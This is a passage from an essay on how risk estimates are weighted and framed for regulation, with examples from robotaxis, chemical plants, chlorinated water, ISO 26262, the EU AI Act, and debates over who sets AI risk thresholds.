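The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the exposure. Suppose each car trip has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, and a passenger takes 1,000 trips a year. Weighting each trip separately and adding up the results gives about 7 per cent, while weighting the yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 once gives about 0.8 per cent, even though the passenger faces the same danger. This makes the formula a poor basis for a safety rule, even if it describes people's choices well.

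Duojia Lu has proposed a more general cognitive version. According to AlphaGalileo's *Risk theory* (2025), Lu treats risk as information produced by human thinking and measures it by the gap between the value people aim for and the value they can realistically expect. Lu suggests that language models combined with other AI technologies could help estimate probabilities. The idea explains why two people may react differently to the same accident rate, since one may have hoped for no deaths and the other for fewer than before. But taken literally, it also means that people can reduce a risk by aiming for less, even if the car kills the same number of people.

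### Describing weights and recommending them

These cognitive formulas describe how people respond to risk. To use them in policy, a regulator needs a reason to think people *should* respond that way. Starr's method needs the same justification, because a society may have accepted a risk out of ignorance, or because the people exposed to it had no power to refuse.

Whether public reactions should count in the calculation depends partly on what causes them. If people fear a technology because they think it kills a thousand times as many people as it does, it is better to correct the figure than to build the mistake into a safety rule. But Friedman (2014), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, examined Americans' reactions to 100 public risks and argued that their priorities mainly reflect judgements about the victims rather than mistakes about the size of the risk. A voter who wants more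 money spent on protecting children than adult smokers may know exactly how many of each die. Better statistics wouldn't change that view, and a regulator can't dismiss it as an error.

Fear can matter even when it is mistaken. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the dread people feel now from the emotions they expect to feel if something goes wrong. People can suffer the dread even if no accident happens, and Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues note in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* that fear of an unlikely accident may do as much harm as the accident itself. That is a reason to count fear as a separate harm instead of accounting for it by multiplying expected deaths. If a million people fear a plant that will almost certainly never kill anyone, multiplying almost zero expected deaths by ten still gives almost zero.

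### Weights do not improve the probability

Conversion is most useful when it shows what people disagree about. In Koopman's imaginary country, robotaxis save all of the roughly 32,500 people a year who die on the roads and aren't pedestrians, but kill about 15,000 more pedestrians. The change is an improvement if a pedestrian's death counts less than

$$\frac{32{,}500}{15{,}000} \approx 2.2$$

times as much as another road death. Someone who supports the robotaxis and also says that pedestrians deserve three times as much protection has to give up one of those views, or explain why the calculation leaves something out. Koopman objects to fixed weights of this kind, but nobody has to adopt a weight permanently to find out where the decision would change.

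The calculation works because the death tolls are given. When the probability itself is uncertain, a weight does nothing to reduce the uncertainty. The consultancies' estimates for the chemical plant in Miller's exercise sometimes differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people lies somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. At \$9.4 million per death, the expected loss is

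$$10^{-7} \times \$94\text{ million} = \$9.40 \quad\text{to}\quad 10^{-3} \times \$94\text{ million} = \$94{,}000$$

a year. A safety valve that costs \$1,000 a year is either a waste of money or a bargain. Using the newer figure of \$13.2 million per death changes both ends by 40 per cent, which is trivial by comparison. Multiplying by a weight for dread would move both ends by the same factor and leave the ratio between them at 10,000.

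Prospect theory's formula narrows the range of estimates without adding any information about the plant. Probabilities of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 differ by a factor of 10,000, while their decision weights differ by a factor of less than 600. The formula only makes it harder to see how much the estimates disagree.

The definition of the event can also introduce value judgements, before anyone applies a weight. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system may seem to have a low or a high probability of harm, depending on whether the event is harm from one interaction or from any interaction during the year. If each interaction has a one in a billion chance of causing serious harm, and people have a billion interactions in a year, the chance of at least one such harm is 63 per cent. Both numbers are correct, but a company would probably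 prefer to advertise the smaller one.

The paper adds that analysts can choose how pessimistic to be. A regulator who wants to avoid unnecessary rules may use a low estimate from the plausible range, and one who worries more about missing a danger may use a high one. This choice depends on which mistake they think would be worse, so it's already a value judgement, even though the result looks like a probability. If someone later adds weight for caution without knowing which estimate the analyst used, the regulator may end up much more cautious than anyone intended.

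### Can all harms share a scale?

A conversion has to express every harm in the same units to produce a single number. The National Academies illustrate the difficulty with drinking water. Chlorine prevents typhoid but reacts with other substances in the water to form chemicals that can cause cancer. Experts agree that these cancers kill fewer people than typhoid once did. But typhoid is a sudden illness that doctors can usually treat, while cancer develops slowly and is often harder to treat, so the death counts leave out differences that people may care about.

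Comparison is still possible. A city deciding whether to chlorinate its water must accept one set of harms or another, and people can often make such a choice without agreeing on how many cases of typhoid are as bad as one case of cancer. The National Academies suggest estimating each kind of harm separately as one alternative to a single total. For a driverless car, this would mean separate figures for deaths of passengers and pedestrians, injuries, and blocked ambulances. Readers could then apply their own weights, though a long list can make it easier to pick the figures that support a view they already hold.

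Regulators can also set limits instead of adding everything up. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes limits on individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies, which often lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and on societal risk, which depends on how many people are exposed. If technical failures kill one person per 100,000 cars each year, a fleet of 1,000 cars causes 0.01 deaths a year, and a fleet of 10 million causes 100. The risk to each driver is the same, but the public may accept the small fleet and be outraged by the large one. Someone still has to choose the limits, but using both keeps regulators from accepting a very high risk to a few people because the average is low, or a large national toll because the risk to each person is tiny.

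### Who sets the weights?

Engineering standards sometimes leave this question to the engineers. Johnsen and colleagues examine ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The standard does not define those concepts or specify who decides whether they are valid, so an engineer can follow every procedure correctly and still have to guess how much risk society will accept.

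Khlaaf and West (2025) make a similar criticism of AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focusing mainly on military uses. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that governments have not agreed on risk thresholds for AI, the levels of risk above which someone must act, and that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead. In their view, talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks has been used to justify lower safety standards. They say that hype and vague claims about what the systems are for have muddled the value judgements needed to put different risks on a common scale.

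Khlaaf and West draw on Starr's later work. Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On the individual scale, each further day that a person is disabled counts as worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On the societal scale, harm is measured by its effect on society as a whole. Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of the two, while autocracies and armies lean towards the societal scale. Starr also thought that in a democracy, the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and elected decision-makers must judge whether it is acceptable.

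Khlaaf and West are right that a threshold includes a value judgement. When an AI company describes the risk of catastrophe from its own models as "low" and releases them, it has decided how much risk other people should bear, and it profits from the release. But their account gives less weight to the argument that a company may have to set a provisional limit because no government has set one. Outsiders can at least challenge a limit that has been published. Starr's division of labour is harder to put into practice than it sounds, because experts make value judgements when they choose the event or the estimate, before any politician sees the result.

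Their comparison of societal weights with autocracy is also weaker than their point about accountability, because whether a weight is democratic depends on how people chose it and whether they can change it. A parliament could vote openly to minimise total deaths, and a dictator could give extra weight to severe harm to individuals.

A regulator who simply compares total deaths is still making a value choice, because the comparison gives every death the same weight, however it came about. That may be the fairest choice, but the people it affects may want to argue about it. Developers can at least make such choices explicit, as *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* proposes. For instance, a company could state that it will not accept a higher risk to pedestrians in return for a lower risk to passengers, and reviewers could then check whether the design follows that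 rule.

Public deliberation is the main alternative to letting experts or companies decide. Meacham, van Straalen and Ashe (2021) propose it for building regulations. Experts and the public, or their representatives, would agree on who is at risk, which data and methods are acceptable, how much uncertainty to tolerate and how to use the results. Meacham and colleagues warn that leaving the decision to the market alone can lead to different interpretations of tolerable risk, and therefore uneven safety.

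The order of those steps matters. Wolski's *Performance Based Fire Safety Design* recounts the stages that the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff saw regulators go through. They first believe that they only have to get the numbers right, and then that they only have to tell people the numbers. Later they believe that they have to explain the numbers or show that people have accepted similar risks before. Eventually they treat the public as partners, while still doing everything else. A company that consults the public only to calibrate a dread multiplier has skipped most of the discussion, because people may want to change the design or the route instead of the multiplier.

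Deliberation has weaknesses too. Johnsen and colleagues note that majority judgements are sound only if most people understand the risk accurately, and often they don't. A majority may also vote for a system that puts most of the danger on a small group, such as people who live beside the test route. Limits on individual risk can protect that group, as can giving its members a larger say. For a general-purpose AI model, it's much less clear whom to invite to deliberate, since an accident or attack could hurt people in countries where the company has never offered the model.
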